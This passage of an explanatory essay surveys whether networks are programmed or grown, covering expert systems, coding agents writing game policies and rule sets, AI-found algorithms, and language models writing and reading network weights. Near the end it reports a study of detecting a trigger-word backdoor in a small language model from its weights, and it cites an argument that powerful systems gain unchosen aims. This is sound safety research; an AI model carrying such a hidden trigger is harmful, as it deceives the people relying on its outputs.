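But the wrong calendar rule gives the same wrong answer every time, and anyone who notices it can point to the missing case. When training data don't settle a case, the random seed may determine the system's answer, and nobody can find that answer by reading what the developers wrote. The second premise is therefore only partly true. The developers' choices specify what the system should do on inputs like the training data, but on other inputs they may leave several incompatible behaviours equally acceptable.

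### Compiled, synthesised or grown

Karpathy's comparison with compiling fails at the same point. A source program fixes the answer to every input, and a correct compiler preserves those answers. Two compilers may produce different machine code for the Luhn check, but both versions will accept the same card numbers. Two training runs on the same data, however, can produce networks that give different answers to the same input.

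Program synthesis, in which software searches for a program that meets a given statement, is a closer match. A synthesis tool can produce a program from a formal statement, like the one for the calendar, and prove that it is correct. If the tool is given examples instead, it faces the same gaps as training. FlashFill, a feature of Microsoft Excel, works from examples. If a user types "A.L." next to "Ada Lovelace", it looks for a short text-editing program that produces the initials and applies it to the rest of the column. Many such programs fit one example, and the tool may choose the wrong one for a person with a middle name. The program is still only a few readable operations, so automating the last step of programming does not by itself make the result opaque. A network is opaque because training searches among settings of thousands or billions of weights.

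Other writers compare training with biology. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who studies the inner workings of networks, said in a 2024 interview with Lex Fridman that people grow networks rather than program them. He compared the architecture to a trellis and the loss to the light that a plant grows towards. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) take the idea further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that engineers understand the procedure that adjusts the weights but cannot tell what the resulting system will do by reading them, much as someone can read a genome without being able to predict the animal. They conclude that developers should expect a powerful system to end up with aims that nobody chose.

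Selective breeding fits this picture well. Breeders choose which animals reproduce and never write a gene. Those who selected chickens for fast growth got fast growth, along with leg and heart problems that they had not asked for. Training gives people more control than that, since they can calculate the slope of the loss for every weight, rerun the process from the start and change the data at will. The four processes differ mainly in what people supply and what that leaves open:

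| Process | What people supply | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Compiling | A complete program | Speed and memory use |
| Synthesis from a formal statement | A condition that every answer must meet | Which of the correct programs comes out |
| Training a network | Examples, a loss and an architecture | The internal method, and behaviour on unfamiliar inputs |
| Selective breeding | A choice of parents | The genes, and all traits not selected for |

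People still design trained systems, even if the systems are grown. Someone chooses the trellis and the light for a plant, and developers choose the loss for a network, which would have turned out differently with a different loss. But the growth comparison does count against the word "algorithm" in the conclusion. In the knapsack case, the engineers wrote the algorithm, used data to set one number in it, and can explain the result to anyone. The developers of a digit reader designed a search that produced a program, and that program may or may not follow a method that anyone could describe.

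## When explicit rules are infeasible, and for whom

Developers usually train a network because they think writing the rules is infeasible. They may mean that skilled people cannot state what they do, that the rules are too many or change too fast, that no short set of rules exists, or that nobody has found the right method yet. A better rule-writer can overturn some of these claims but not others, and language models have recently become good at writing rules.

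### What "infeasible" can mean

The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". People pick out a familiar face among thousands without being able to say how. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958) he worked out a rule that cyclists follow without knowing it, though memorising it would not teach anyone to ride. Cyclists steer towards the side on which they are falling, and for a given lean, the curvature they need is inversely proportional to the square of their speed.

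One way to test whether a skill is tacit in this way is to ask experts to write down their rules, apply the rules mechanically, and count the errors. Ryszard Michalski and Richard Chilausky did this for soybean diseases in 1980, comparing a plant pathologist's rules with rules that a program derived from 290 diagnosed plants. On 340 other plants, the expert's rules ranked the right disease first in 71.8% of cases and the derived rules did so in 97.6%, so good rules existed that the expert could not supply.

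Upkeep can also make explicit rules infeasible. In the 1980s, Digital Equipment Corporation used a program called XCON to work out which parts a computer order needed. Engineers could state every rule, but there were several thousand of them, and about half changed each year as the products changed. Rules like these are feasible only if people can revise them faster than they go out of date, at a cost that the results justify.

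For some tasks, no short set of rules exists. Any program that turns the names in a telephone directory into the right numbers must be about as long as the directory. Finding a program much shorter than the list of correct answers would disprove the claim that a task has no short rules, but failing to find one proves little, because no general procedure can find the length of the shortest program. For example, an ordinary file compressor shrinks a million digits of π hardly more than it shrinks random digits, although a few lines of code can generate the digits of π.

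Finally, a short method may exist that nobody has found. Until 2002, nobody knew a fast way to test whether any given number is prime without relying on chance or unproved assumptions. Then Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena published one that fits on a page. To settle whether a short method exists, someone must find one or prove that there is none.

Reading handwritten digits is clearly a tacit skill, but nobody knows whether a short rule for it exists. People who call the task infeasible to program often mean both that we can't explain how we do it and that no short rule exists.

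### From rules to data

In the 1970s and 1980s, researchers and companies built expert systems, programs that applied hundreds or thousands of if-then rules taken from specialists. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, who led much of this work, said the bottleneck was acquiring the specialists' knowledge. Specialists left out steps they took without noticing, and a new rule could change the effect of older ones.

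Machine translation moved away from written rules in stages. In 1954, Georgetown University and IBM translated some sixty Russian sentences with six grammar rules and a vocabulary of 250 words. Later systems needed far more rules and still struggled with ordinary text. Around 1990, another group at IBM used the English and French records of the Canadian parliament to estimate which words tend to be translations of each other. Google switched from statistical methods like this to neural networks in 2016, and its researchers reported that the change cut translation errors by about 60% on average.

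In computer vision, the change came with the 2012 competition on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. A network built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton left the right category out of its five guesses for 15.3% of the images. The best rival system, which used hand-designed visual features, did so for 26.2%.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, generalized from such cases in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Researchers had repeatedly built their own understanding of chess, Go, speech or vision into their systems. This helped at first, but in the long run, general methods that improve with more computation, such as search and learning, did better.

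The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied a week later in *A Better Lesson* that people had only moved their ingenuity elsewhere. For example, people designed the networks that succeeded at vision to treat an object the same way wherever it appears in the picture. Without that built-in knowledge, a network would need many more examples. Brooks is right that such design choices matter, but they are far less detailed than a rule for recognising a dog, so his reply limits Sutton's conclusion without reversing it.

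Sutton's argument is about where a system's knowledge comes from, and it does not show that explicit rules are a bad way to express that knowledge. One of his own examples, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, searched enormous numbers of positions using a program people had written. The soybean program, meanwhile, produced its rules from data. We therefore can't infer from the failures of expert systems what happens when something other than a person writes the rules.

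### A Breakout program written by a coding agent

Jiayi Weng maintains EnvPool, a collection of simulated games and robots, and wanted a lightweight way to test them without running a neural network. In *Learning Beyond Gradients*, Weng (2026) describes asking Codex to write ordinary programs that play the games and control the robots. Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, which uses a language model, in this case GPT-5.4, to write, run and revise programs on its own. The programs are policies, meaning they choose each action based on what the player can observe.

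In the Atari game Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. The highest possible score is 864. Codex's first working policy scored 99, and a later version reached 387 by calculating where the ball would land. That version rarely missed, but the ball settled into a loop in which it hit no more bricks. Codex found the loop by looking at a video and the last few dozen steps, and added a rule to hit the ball off-centre after a long time without points, which raised the score to 507.

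The next problem was that the paddle ran too far ahead of fast, low balls. Shortening the lead brought the score to 839. To gain the last 25 points, Codex made the policy stop aiming off-centre as the ball came close to the paddle late in the game, and correct for a one-step delay in the paddle's movement. The policy then scored 864 in all three games.

This version read the ball's position from the console's memory. Codex then replaced the memory reading with code that finds the ball by its colour on the screen, and reached 864 again after 14,504 more game steps. Weng points out that the 14,504 steps don't include those Codex had already used to discover the rules.

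An earlier system needed more human help. Kuang, Rong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Game-Playing Agents with Generative Code Optimization*, also had a language model revise a Python policy, and scored 353 in Breakout, where human players average about 30. But they supplied the position and speed of every object, an outline of the program, and strategic hints such as tunnelling through the bricks. Weng instead gave Codex a procedure, because simply asking for a winning strategy had produced mediocre results. He told it to keep records, inspect its failures, revise the policy and rerun the old tests.

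Simulated robots were harder. For Ant, a four-legged robot, Codex wrote a rhythmic gait that scored 2,291, then raised the score to 3,162 by adding corrections for steering and rhythm. It then added look-ahead, so that at every step the policy tries dozens of small variations of the gait in a physics simulator and uses the first move of the best one. This raised the average to about 6,006, which is within the common range for reinforcement learning with neural networks. But the policy needs to run an accurate simulator of the robot while it walks, which a trained network usually does not.

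Weng also ran the procedure on 57 Atari games, with three attempts for each of two kinds of input, for a total of 342 runs. He gave no hints during the runs. He scaled the scores so that 0 is random play and 1 is a human player's score. With the better input for each game, the median was 0.83. Two versions of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, reached 0.80 and 0.98. PPO was much stronger in some games, including Atlantis and Video Pinball. The comparison is based on steps in the game and excludes the computation Codex used to read logs and write code.

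The method did worst at *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player must make a long series of correct moves before scoring. Codex's best run got 400 points by replaying a fixed route of 86 manoeuvres, almost without reacting to what happened on the screen. Weng also cannot imagine an agent solving ImageNet in plain Python. GPT-6 Astra wrote digit-reading networks without seeing any images, and their weak performance fits that view.

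Weng thinks past rule-based systems failed because they were hard to maintain. A person who fixes one case breaks another, and eventually nobody dares to delete anything, whereas a coding agent can rerun every old test after each change. Codex's Breakout program supports this, since a person could have written any one of its rules. But maintenance was not the only problem with expert systems, because the soybean expert could not state good rules in the first place. Codex avoided that problem because it could try each rule in the game and see the score instead of asking an expert.

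### Policies written from a simulator's source code

An agent might write better rules if it could read how a task works. *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested this in November 2026 by giving Codex, now with GPT-6 Astra, the source code of 16 simulated tasks. The code specifies how every action changes the situation and what earns a reward. The finished policies that Codex wrote received only the same observations as the competing networks. Codex could use up to 1,600 trial episodes per task, while the networks trained for 2 to 10 million steps.

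The written policies beat standard reinforcement learning in 15 of the 16 tasks. The exception was a StarCraft battle of eight marines against nine, which the trained network won 94.8% of the time and the written policy 85.3%. Zhang and colleagues also had Codex write policies without access to the source code. The averages for each group of four tasks were:

| Tasks | Reinforcement learning | Written without source code | Written with source code |
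|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft battles (% won) | 42.7 | 91.5 | 96.2 |
| Grid mazes (% solved) | 28.5 | 100 | 100 |
| Group coordination (score, closer to 0 is better) | −69.7 | −36.7 | −36.5 |
| Landing and walking (score) | 122.4 | 195.0 | 212.4 |

Most of the advantage remained without access to the source code. Access improved the result in eight tasks, worsened it in three and made no difference in five. Access mattered much more when Codex could not experiment and had only recordings of a kitchen robot, few of which showed the complete task. On that task, policies written with the source code scored 96.2 and those written without it scored 40.9. The code defines when each object counts as correctly placed, so Codex could work out which movements in the recordings had succeeded.

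The amount of experience Codex saved varied widely by task. In a maze with a locked door, Codex needed 1,789 steps to reach an 80% success rate, while DreamerV3, a system that learns to predict its surroundings, needed 400,000. Codex needed 529,773 steps to teach a two-legged robot to walk, not many fewer than PPO's 633,333, and the robot ended up walking better under DreamerV3.

Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill (2026), in *When are LLM's sufficient policy optimizers for sequential RL tasks?*, found a similar pattern with another model. They told Gemini 3 Pro what a policy could observe, what it could do and what earned a reward, but not how the environment would respond. Its policies matched or beat the best reinforcement learning result in 15 of 19 environments. Some of these were randomly generated grids with unlabelled types of squares, including one that sometimes sent the player back to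 the start. The model wrote policies for these grids that estimated from experience what each type did and then planned a route with a textbook algorithm.

Its policies did worse than reinforcement learning when they had to control a simulated robot's joints directly, but they did well with a robot arm when an action meant moving the hand a given distance. Zhang and colleagues also found that their policies were weak at precise control, averaging 59.9 on walking tasks learned from recordings, compared with 80.6 for the best competing method. Balancing a body by controlling its joints resembles Polanyi's cycling example, and language models, like people, seem to have trouble putting such skills into rules. Weng's Ant is only a partial exception, because its policy relied on a simulator for the fine adjustments.

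### Rule sets from labelled examples

A game gives a score for every attempt, but many practical tasks come only with a table of past cases. *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (Kumar, Cohen and Cohen, 2026) introduces CLIPPER, a system that has a language model write rules for such tables. Its tasks include predicting whether a bank's client will accept an offer and whether a patient will have a stroke.

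CLIPPER builds its rule set one rule at a time:

1. It shows the model at most 100 labelled cases and asks for one rule, a Python function that tests a few conditions.
2. It runs the rule on all the training cases. Every case has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Let *p* be the total weight of the positive cases that the rule picks out, and *q* that of the negative ones.
3. It gives the rule a vote of α = ½ ln(*p*/*q*), apart from a small correction that avoids division by zero.
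4. It multiplies the weights of the positive cases that the rule picked out by *e*^(−α) and those of the negative ones by *e*^α, rescales all the weights, and draws the next sample accordingly.

If *p* is 0.3 and *q* is 0.1, the vote is ½ ln 3, or 0.55. After step 4, each group has a weight of 0.17 before rescaling, so the same rule would now get a vote of zero and the model has to find a different one. To classify a new case, CLIPPER adds the votes of the rules that apply to it and a default vote.

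The main comparison was with SLIPPER, a 1999 program that uses the same procedure but finds each rule by a mechanical search. When both programs worked from samples of 100 cases, CLIPPER made fewer errors at all nine training set sizes. With 1,200 training cases, its error rate was 22.5%, against 23.4% for SLIPPER. SLIPPER can also search all the cases at once, and with enough cases it then makes fewer errors than CLIPPER. With 2,000 cases, its error rate was 21.3%, against 22.2% for a version of CLIPPER that let the language model check draft rules on the full data. The language model was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which is small and cheap.

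The difference was larger for text. On spam and product or film reviews, with 750 training examples and rules that could only test which words appear, CLIPPER had an error rate of 16.4% and SLIPPER 26.0%. The model already has information about which words express disappointment, whereas SLIPPER must learn this from the examples. To measure how much such information helps with tables, Kumar and colleagues replaced all column and category names with meaningless codes. With 250 training examples, the error rate rose from 22.7% to 23.8%.

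The model's knowledge was less useful without repeated feedback. When Kumar and colleagues asked the model for a complete classifier at once, its error rate with 1,200 cases was 24.8%, compared with 22.4% for rules built one at a time. They also gave the whole task to general coding agents such as Codex and Claude Code. These agents often wrote a program to search for rules instead of writing the rules themselves, and several tried to download an existing rule learner. With 250 cases, the best agent had an error rate of 22.9%. CLIPPER's was 23.5%, at a fraction of the cost of most of the stronger agents.

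CLIPPER's rule sets typically contain between 5 and 14 rules, few enough for a person to read. The language model has no part in classifying new cases, so someone who disputes a decision can check which rules applied and how much each one counted.

### Whether this is writing or learning

Valiant defines machine learning as acquiring a program without explicit programming. The Breakout policy was learned from Weng's perspective, since he wrote none of its rules, but Codex wrote every line of it explicitly. Weng calls the process "heuristic learning", and Kuang and colleagues use "trainable" for the parts of the program that the model may rewrite.

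In these systems, the coding agent acts as the learner, taking in feedback and returning a changed program. Gradient descent adjusts every weight slightly, whereas a coding agent changes a few lines based on a guess about what went wrong. Some of its changes still resemble weight updates, as when Codex lowered a speed threshold from 0.29 to 0.22 after the two-legged robot had fallen several times. But the Breakout rule for escaping from a loop added a mechanism that no adjustment of the existing numbers would have produced.

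Because feedback shaped these rules, they can overfit just as weights can. Early versions of Weng's policy for a first-person shooter contained special instructions, later removed, for particular random starting conditions. Zhang and colleagues' policy for battles of eight marines against nine, after one revision without further trials, won 94.3% of battles of ten against eleven but no battles of 27 against 30. Someone reading the code could not have predicted those percentages. Written policies therefore need testing on new cases as much as networks do. Zhang and colleagues used fresh random seeds for their final scores.

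Readable rules make a failure easier to investigate. In one StarCraft policy, a ranged unit retreats when the nearest enemy swordsman comes within 2.8 units of length, or within 5.7 if the ranged unit has just fired. A reader can see what this rule is for and change it, but can't see why the first threshold should be 2.8 rather than 3.

The small numbers of trial steps also exclude what the agents learned beforehand. Language models were trained on text about Breakout, robot gaits and route planning. In one case, a policy written for Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill contained a maze layout from public documentation, so they had to switch to a new maze. Their comparison with networks that start from random weights shows what a developer can gain by using a pretrained model, but not that writing rules needs less experience overall.

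### Methods that were new to the experts

The games and tables involved familiar techniques, such as calculating a bounce or combining a few conditions. Coding agents have also found methods that specialists had looked for without success. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025, has language models propose changes to a program, scores every version automatically, and makes further changes to the best ones.

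The usual method for multiplying two 2 × 2 matrices needs 8 multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to do it with 7, and applying his method twice handles 4 × 4 matrices with 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that needs 48 when the entries are complex numbers. The method is a list of 48 products and the sums that combine them, so anyone can check it by multiplying out. AlphaEvolve also wrote a short formula for assigning jobs to Google's computers, which recovers 0.7% of the company's computing resources on average. DeepMind preferred it to a policy trained by reinforcement learning partly because engineers can read and debug it.

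*New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that in October 2026 an internal OpenAI model found a method for multiplying *n* × *n* matrices whose number of steps grows as *n*^2.25. The previous best exponent was about 2.37. No one has yet found a case where the new method is faster in practice.

A result from the same month concerns two problems whose standard solutions are taught in introductory courses. The first, 3SUM, is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The standard method sorts the list, then takes each number in turn and looks for two others that cancel it. In the list −7, −3, 1, 2, 6, the two numbers that cancel −7 must add up to 7. The method first tries the two ends of the remaining list, −3 and 6. Their sum is too small, so it replaces −3 with the next number, 1, and finds that 1 + 6 = 7. For a list of *n* numbers, this takes about *n*² steps. The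 second problem, all-pairs shortest paths, is to find the shortest distance between every two points in a network, such as the towns on a road map. The standard methods take about *n*³ steps for *n* points.

Over decades, researchers had reduced these step counts only by factors that grow more slowly than any power of *n*. They came to assume that the exponents 2 and 3 could not be lowered, and used this assumption to argue that many other problems are hard. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both hypotheses with exponents of 1.9992 and 2.9995. An internal Anthropic version of Claude discovered the algorithm. Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified, strengthened and extended it, and Claude verified the main results with Lean, a program that checks proofs.

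The algorithm starts by using known methods to turn both problems into the task of computing a small share of the entries in the very large product of a tall, narrow matrix and a short, wide one. Calculating those entries one at a time is slow, and calculating the whole product includes many entries that aren't needed. A method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982 splits the multiplication into smaller and smaller ones, like a branching tree. The new algorithm follows only the branches that lead to a wanted entry. Alman and Vassilevska Williams prove that the wanted entries share enough branches for the total to fall below the size of the full product. Without that overlap, the algorithm could have needed nearly every branch and saved nothing.

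They had tried similar approaches themselves, starting from other formulas for matrix multiplication, and failed. The formula that works dates from 1981, so for more than forty years 3SUM was one of the tasks with a better method that nobody had found.

The improvement has no practical use so far. For a list of a billion numbers, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 cuts the number of steps by about 1.6%. The list would need about 10³⁷⁶ numbers for the steps to be halved. These figures ignore the new method's fixed overhead, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams call enormous. They also found versions with slightly better exponents with Claude, but left them out because they were much more complicated.

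A few weeks later, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that a model had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, another well-known assumption, which holds that some problems require trying nearly every possible answer. Russell Impagliazzo, who co-proposed it, told AFP he would have preferred a human discoverer who could explain their thinking. In AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), he says the thought process behind a solution is often worth more than the solution, and that access to the model is the closest substitute for that process. The 3SUM algorithm is explicit, and a specialist can follow it line by line, but the ability to find it came from training, and nobody has written that ability down as rules.

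## Networks written from rules compared with trained ones

A Breakout policy in Python and a trained Breakout network differ both in form and in how they were made, so either difference could explain a gap between their scores. Researchers can separate the two by keeping the architecture fixed and changing only how the weights are set. In a written network, a person or a language model sets the weights from a stated rule, without training. Researchers can compare this network directly with a trained one that has the same units and connections, as long as they keep track of what the writer and the learner each knew about the task.

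### Compilers from programs to weights

In the early 1990s, a system called KBANN turned logical rules into a network's connections and starting weights. RASP, from 2021, is a small programming language whose operations match what a transformer, the architecture behind large language models, can compute. Tracr, from 2023, compiles RASP programs into transformer weights. Its makers wanted networks they already understood so they could test methods for explaining networks. In *Compiling to linear neurons* (2025), Velez-Ginorio, Amin and colleagues proved that their compiler for a small language called Cajal is correct. The compiler represents "true" as (1, 0) and "false" as (0, 1), so "not" becomes the matrix that swaps the two entries. The team used Cajal to build a network that leaves an image of a 1 unchanged and turns any other digit into a 1. They wrote the "if … then … else" themselves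 and trained the parts that recognise a 1 and draw one. Networks with written parts learned faster and from less data than networks without them.

### A Breakout network in a single reply

All these compilers need a program in a formal language. On 2 November 2026, Rikiya Takehi and three colleagues at MIT published a blog post, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, in which a language model started from an ordinary description of the task. In weight-space programming, a language model reads or writes a network's weights directly. Oksanen (2026) reports in *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* that the post covers eight experiments with GPT-6 Astra, most of them run only once.

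In one experiment, Astra received the rules and source code of Breakout from MinAtar, a miniature version of the Atari games with its own scoring. It had to reply with all 20,486 weights of a network and could not run any code. The network scored 517, while one with the same architecture scored 25 after 500 million steps of PPO training.

Goworek and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute in London started repeating the experiments the next day and spent three days on them. Astra's Breakout networks scored 514, 550 and 307. To test whether Astra was recalling a network it had seen, they also asked it for networks to play mirrored and upside-down versions of Breakout that exist nowhere else. These networks averaged 515 on both versions, while a network written for the standard game scored almost nothing on them. Results on the other games were mixed. Astra averaged 66 on Asterix and 26 on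 Seaquest, compared with 53 on each in the original post.

The PPO score of 25 is probably a weak baseline. A 2024 study reported about 679 for a tuned version of PPO on MinAtar Breakout, though its set-up and scoring may have differed. The experiment shows that a language model can write a network that plays well, but it is poor evidence that written networks play better than trained ones.

Goworek and colleagues also asked several models for the same strategy as a Python program. Their Breakout scores were:

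| Model | Released | Python program | Written network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 580 | 31 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 626 | 112 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 696 | 457 |

Opus 5 had a working strategy for Breakout but could not put it into network weights. Opus 5.5 could, but two of its three runs reached the output limit before it wrote any weights, and these were scored as zero. Its one finished network scored 336. The programs scored higher than the networks throughout, so code is the better choice if the only goal is to play the game.

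### How the written network works

The board is a 10 by 10 grid with six channels, one for each kind of object, which makes 600 inputs of 0 or 1. The network has two layers of 32 units and six outputs, one per action. Astra used only six of the 32 units in the first layer. Two of them track which way the ball is moving, and the other four predict the column where it will land after bouncing off the walls. The second layer moves the paddle towards that column. Nothing in the network depends on the bricks, so it returns the ball without aiming at them.

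A simplified example shows how weighted sums can do this. In it, the columns are numbered 0 to 9, and the ball moves one column sideways for every row it falls and turns back at column 9.

1. To find the direction, give each cell for the ball a weight equal to its column number, and each cell for the ball's previous position minus its column number. If the ball has moved from column 6 to column 7, the sum is 7 − 6 = 1. For a ball moving left it would be −1.
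2. To find the landing column, add the rows still to fall. With five rows left, a ball in column 7 moving right would reach column 12 if there were no wall. One unit outputs this 12, and another outputs max(0, 12 − 9) = 3, the distance past the wall.
3. The next layer combines them as 12 − 2 × 3 = 6, which is where the ball lands after the bounce.
4. Both units must stay off when the ball moves left, so add 100 × (direction − 1) to each of their sums. This adds 0 for a ball moving right and −200 for a ball moving left, and the cut at zero then makes the output 0.

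The last step is an "if" statement made of weights. Large numbers turn a gradual sum into an on/off switch, and the weights into the second layer of Astra's network are all in the hundreds, up to 1,000. The weights of a trained network look very different:

| Breakout network | Share of weights set | Median size | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by Astra | 4% | 10 | 1,000 |
| Written by Opus 5.5 | 6% | 30 | 108 |
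| Trained with PPO | Nearly all | 0.08 | Below 9 |

Goworek and colleagues then tested whether the strategy could be recovered from the weights. They gave Astra's network to two coding agents, one using Opus 5.5 and one using Astra, along with the game's rules and source code. The agents could analyse the weights with Python but were told not to run the network or simulate the game. Each wrote a Python program within about six minutes. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested, and the agents' explanations matched the design that Astra had described when it wrote the weights. The agents also succeeded when told nothing about the game. In Seiller's terms, the network has a succinct algorithm, which both agents found independently.

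### Written and trained digit readers

A few exact rules are enough to play Breakout, but reading handwriting is hard to reduce to such rules. The digit readers that Astra wrote for Goworek and colleagues got only about 50% of the test images right. Comparing images with average pictures got 82% right, and a trained network got 97%. These differences show how much learning from data adds on this task.

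Astra designed its digit readers much as it had designed its Breakout player. The first layer detects strokes, bars, the insides of loops and ink in certain regions. The second layer compares these features with several imagined ways of drawing each digit. The networks recognised 74–86% of the 0s and 1s but only 17–23% of the 9s. Networks written for digits rotated by a quarter turn did equally well, at 49.4%, so Astra was again working from the task rather than from memory.

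The written networks lacked measurements of real handwriting. Astra could describe a 9 as a loop with a tail, but not where those parts fall on a 28 by 28 grid when thousands of people write them. The average pictures contain little besides that information. They amount to 7,840 numbers, less than a third as many as the network has, and involve no strokes or loops, yet they beat Astra's design by 32 percentage points. Training also fits features to the data, which adds another 15 points.

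The experiment covered one fuzzy task and one small architecture, with three runs, and Astra could not see examples or revise its network after a test. Ok and Lee (2026) tried two more fuzzy tasks in *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers*, with Claude Opus 5.5 writing the networks. The first task was sorting small colour photographs into ten classes such as "cat" and "truck". The second was sorting news articles into four topics, and for this Opus saw only the topic names and a list of 2,000 common words.

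| Task | Guessing | Written network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 10% | 50% | 97% |
| Colour photographs | 10% | 21–28% | 49–71% |
| News topics | 25% | 83–85% | 84–87% |

The ranges cover different architectures. The networks for photographs learned from 45,000 labelled images, and those for news learned from 10,000 labelled articles. Showing 192 photographs of each class to Opus hardly helped.

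Ok and Lee attribute the greater difficulty of writing a network for photographs than for news to what the inputs mean. Both tasks are fuzzy, but a writer can say why the word "goalkeeper" should count towards sport, while no one can say what a single pixel near the middle of a photograph means. They tested this by having an image model trained on other pictures replace each patch of a photograph with one of 256 codes. Opus looked at a few examples of each code and wrote a table linking codes to classes, which classified 96.1% of the photographs correctly. Training on the same codes with only 100 labelled photographs got 95.8%, so most of the accuracy came from the image model, which had itself learned from data.

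### Unpublished games and further training

Breakout is a famous game, and Astra had certainly read about how to play it. Lehmann (2026), in *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*, used 20 families of puzzle games that had never been published. Each language model received a game's source code without some of its levels, and had to set the 57,289 weights of a fixed network that would then play the missing levels. It could revise its weights up to three times after seeing how they did on the levels it had. For comparison, Lehmann trained the same network to imitate a program that plays each game perfectly. The percentages of attempts that succeeded were:

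| Source of the weights | Levels available beforehand | Held-out levels |
|---|---|---|
| Written by Astra | 80 | 56 |
| Trained on the available levels | 95 | 11 |
| Trained on all levels, including the held-out ones | 94 | 90 |

The bottom row shows that weights for the held-out levels exist and that training can find them if it includes those levels. When training did not include them, it found weights that fitted the available levels and little else. Redrawing the available levels with different colours and shapes lowered the trained network's success from 92% to 13%, whereas Astra's networks lost about one percentage point. Lehmann warns that this comparison reflects a difference in information more than in methods, because Astra had read the rules in the source code and the trained network had been trained on only 15 to 30 starting positions per family. Astra's Python programs, written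 from the same source code, solved all the held-out levels.

When the models could also design the architecture, Astra's success rose to 90%. In the networks that the four strongest models designed, 93% of the weights were exactly zero, and most of the others were small whole numbers or powers of two. Lehmann calls these networks "programs in network form". But when Astra's architectures were trained from random weights instead of Astra's own, they solved only 1% of the held-out levels, partly because the slope of the loss was zero at the start in many of them.

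One hope for written networks was that training could improve them further. When Lehmann trained the fixed network with PPO, success on held-out levels fell from 50% to 1%. PPO did this damage by slightly disturbing the weights, not by teaching a worse strategy. Its first recorded change to the weights was about one part in 10,000 of their typical size, and a random change of the same size did as much damage. Even random noise of one part in 10 million lowered success from 51% to 31%, mostly by making weights that should be exactly zero slightly different from zero. The network may be this sensitive partly because it repeats one of its layers 128 times for every move. An error that grew by 10% with each repetition would end up about 200,000 times larger.

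This result rests mainly on three or four game families, which reward a player only for finishing a level. Smaller training steps did less harm but still left success at 22–25%. Written networks for other tasks have survived training. Ok and Lee trained their written news networks on 100 labelled articles and kept their accuracy at about 84%, while the same architectures reached at most 64% from random weights. Oksanen had language models write a 253-weight network to steer a tractor, allowing 25 simulated test drives. The written networks steered a real tractor without anyone intervening. Gradient descent was more accurate but needed far more simulation, and the written networks were good starting points for it. A slightly wrong weight can break a game network built from exact switches, but it matters little in a news network, which adds up the evidence from many words.

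### Reading networks that came from training

Two agents had recovered the exact program behind Astra's written network. Reading a trained network is harder. Astra and Opus 5.5 named the right game every time when Goworek and colleagues showed them the weights of the four trained game networks from the MIT post, and did no better than chance with shuffled weights. But most of the information that identifies the game is in the first layer. Gradient descent changes each weight there in proportion to its input, so if an object never appears in some cell, that input is always zero and its weights stay at their small starting values. The large weights therefore form a map of where each kind of object appeared during training.

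To separate knowing the layout from knowing the game, Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three games of their own and showed Astra the weights:

- In Whac-A-Mole, the player walks to a mole and hits it by choosing "do nothing". Astra found all nine holes and named the game in all three runs, but thought that the player collected a mole by stepping on it.
- In the second game, an asteroid falls towards a spaceship that shoots at it. Astra found the moving target on the bottom row and the hazards on the way, but missed that the ship fires them, and called the game Frogger.
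- In the third, the player stays on the middle row and shoots up or down. In one run of three, Astra inferred that "up" and "down" must fire, because they had strong weights although the player never left the row. No run noticed that a missed shot comes back from the other side.

An earlier Whac-A-Mole network had learned to use only six of the nine holes, and Astra found exactly those six, so it was reading the weights. It recovered where things are but mostly missed what the actions do. The comparison with the written network is not quite fair, because the agents that decompiled the written network could use Python and Astra had no tools here.

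In a study by Ahmed, familiar categories also misled Opus 5.5 about image-recognition networks. One network classified satellite images with 99.6% accuracy, but Opus 5.5 described it as a network for animal photographs. Its input size matched that of a well-known collection of animal and vehicle photographs. The architecture did not always determine the answer, because Opus 5.5 correctly described two networks that shared another architecture, one trained on photographs and the other on Japanese characters.

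The results were similar for small language models, which matter more for safety. Goworek and colleagues trained one to produce gibberish whenever a trigger word appeared, and asked Astra to pick it out from a pair by reading the weights alone. Astra picked the right model in all 10 runs when the harmful examples had been mixed in throughout training. When they came at the end, it was right in 7 of 10, which could be luck. In the runs with mixed-in examples, it noticed that some rare tokens had trained weights in one model and untouched ones in the other. It took these tokens for the trigger, but they probably came from the gibberish. It never found the real trigger word or described the harmful behaviour.

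### What the critics said

Critics had responded to the MIT post within days, and Goworek and colleagues accept most of their points. Sean Goedecke denied that the models' reading is superhuman, because he had plotted the first-layer weights with a few lines of code and got maps that people can read too. Matthew Honnibal objected to the post's claim that language models read weights "natively". Only three of the experiments used raw weights alone. In the others, Astra could analyse the weights with Python, and in one case it could also run the network. Andreas Maier argued that writing a network from scratch amounts to compiling a program that the model has designed by hand. The exact decompiling supports him, and so does the finding that models could write the strategy as code before they could write it as weights.

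The replication still produced a new result, since no earlier general-purpose model had managed the translation into weights. The paper also lists its limitations: most results come from one to five runs, the two model families under test wrote most of the code for the experiments, and nobody outside the team has reviewed that code.

### Weights from a description

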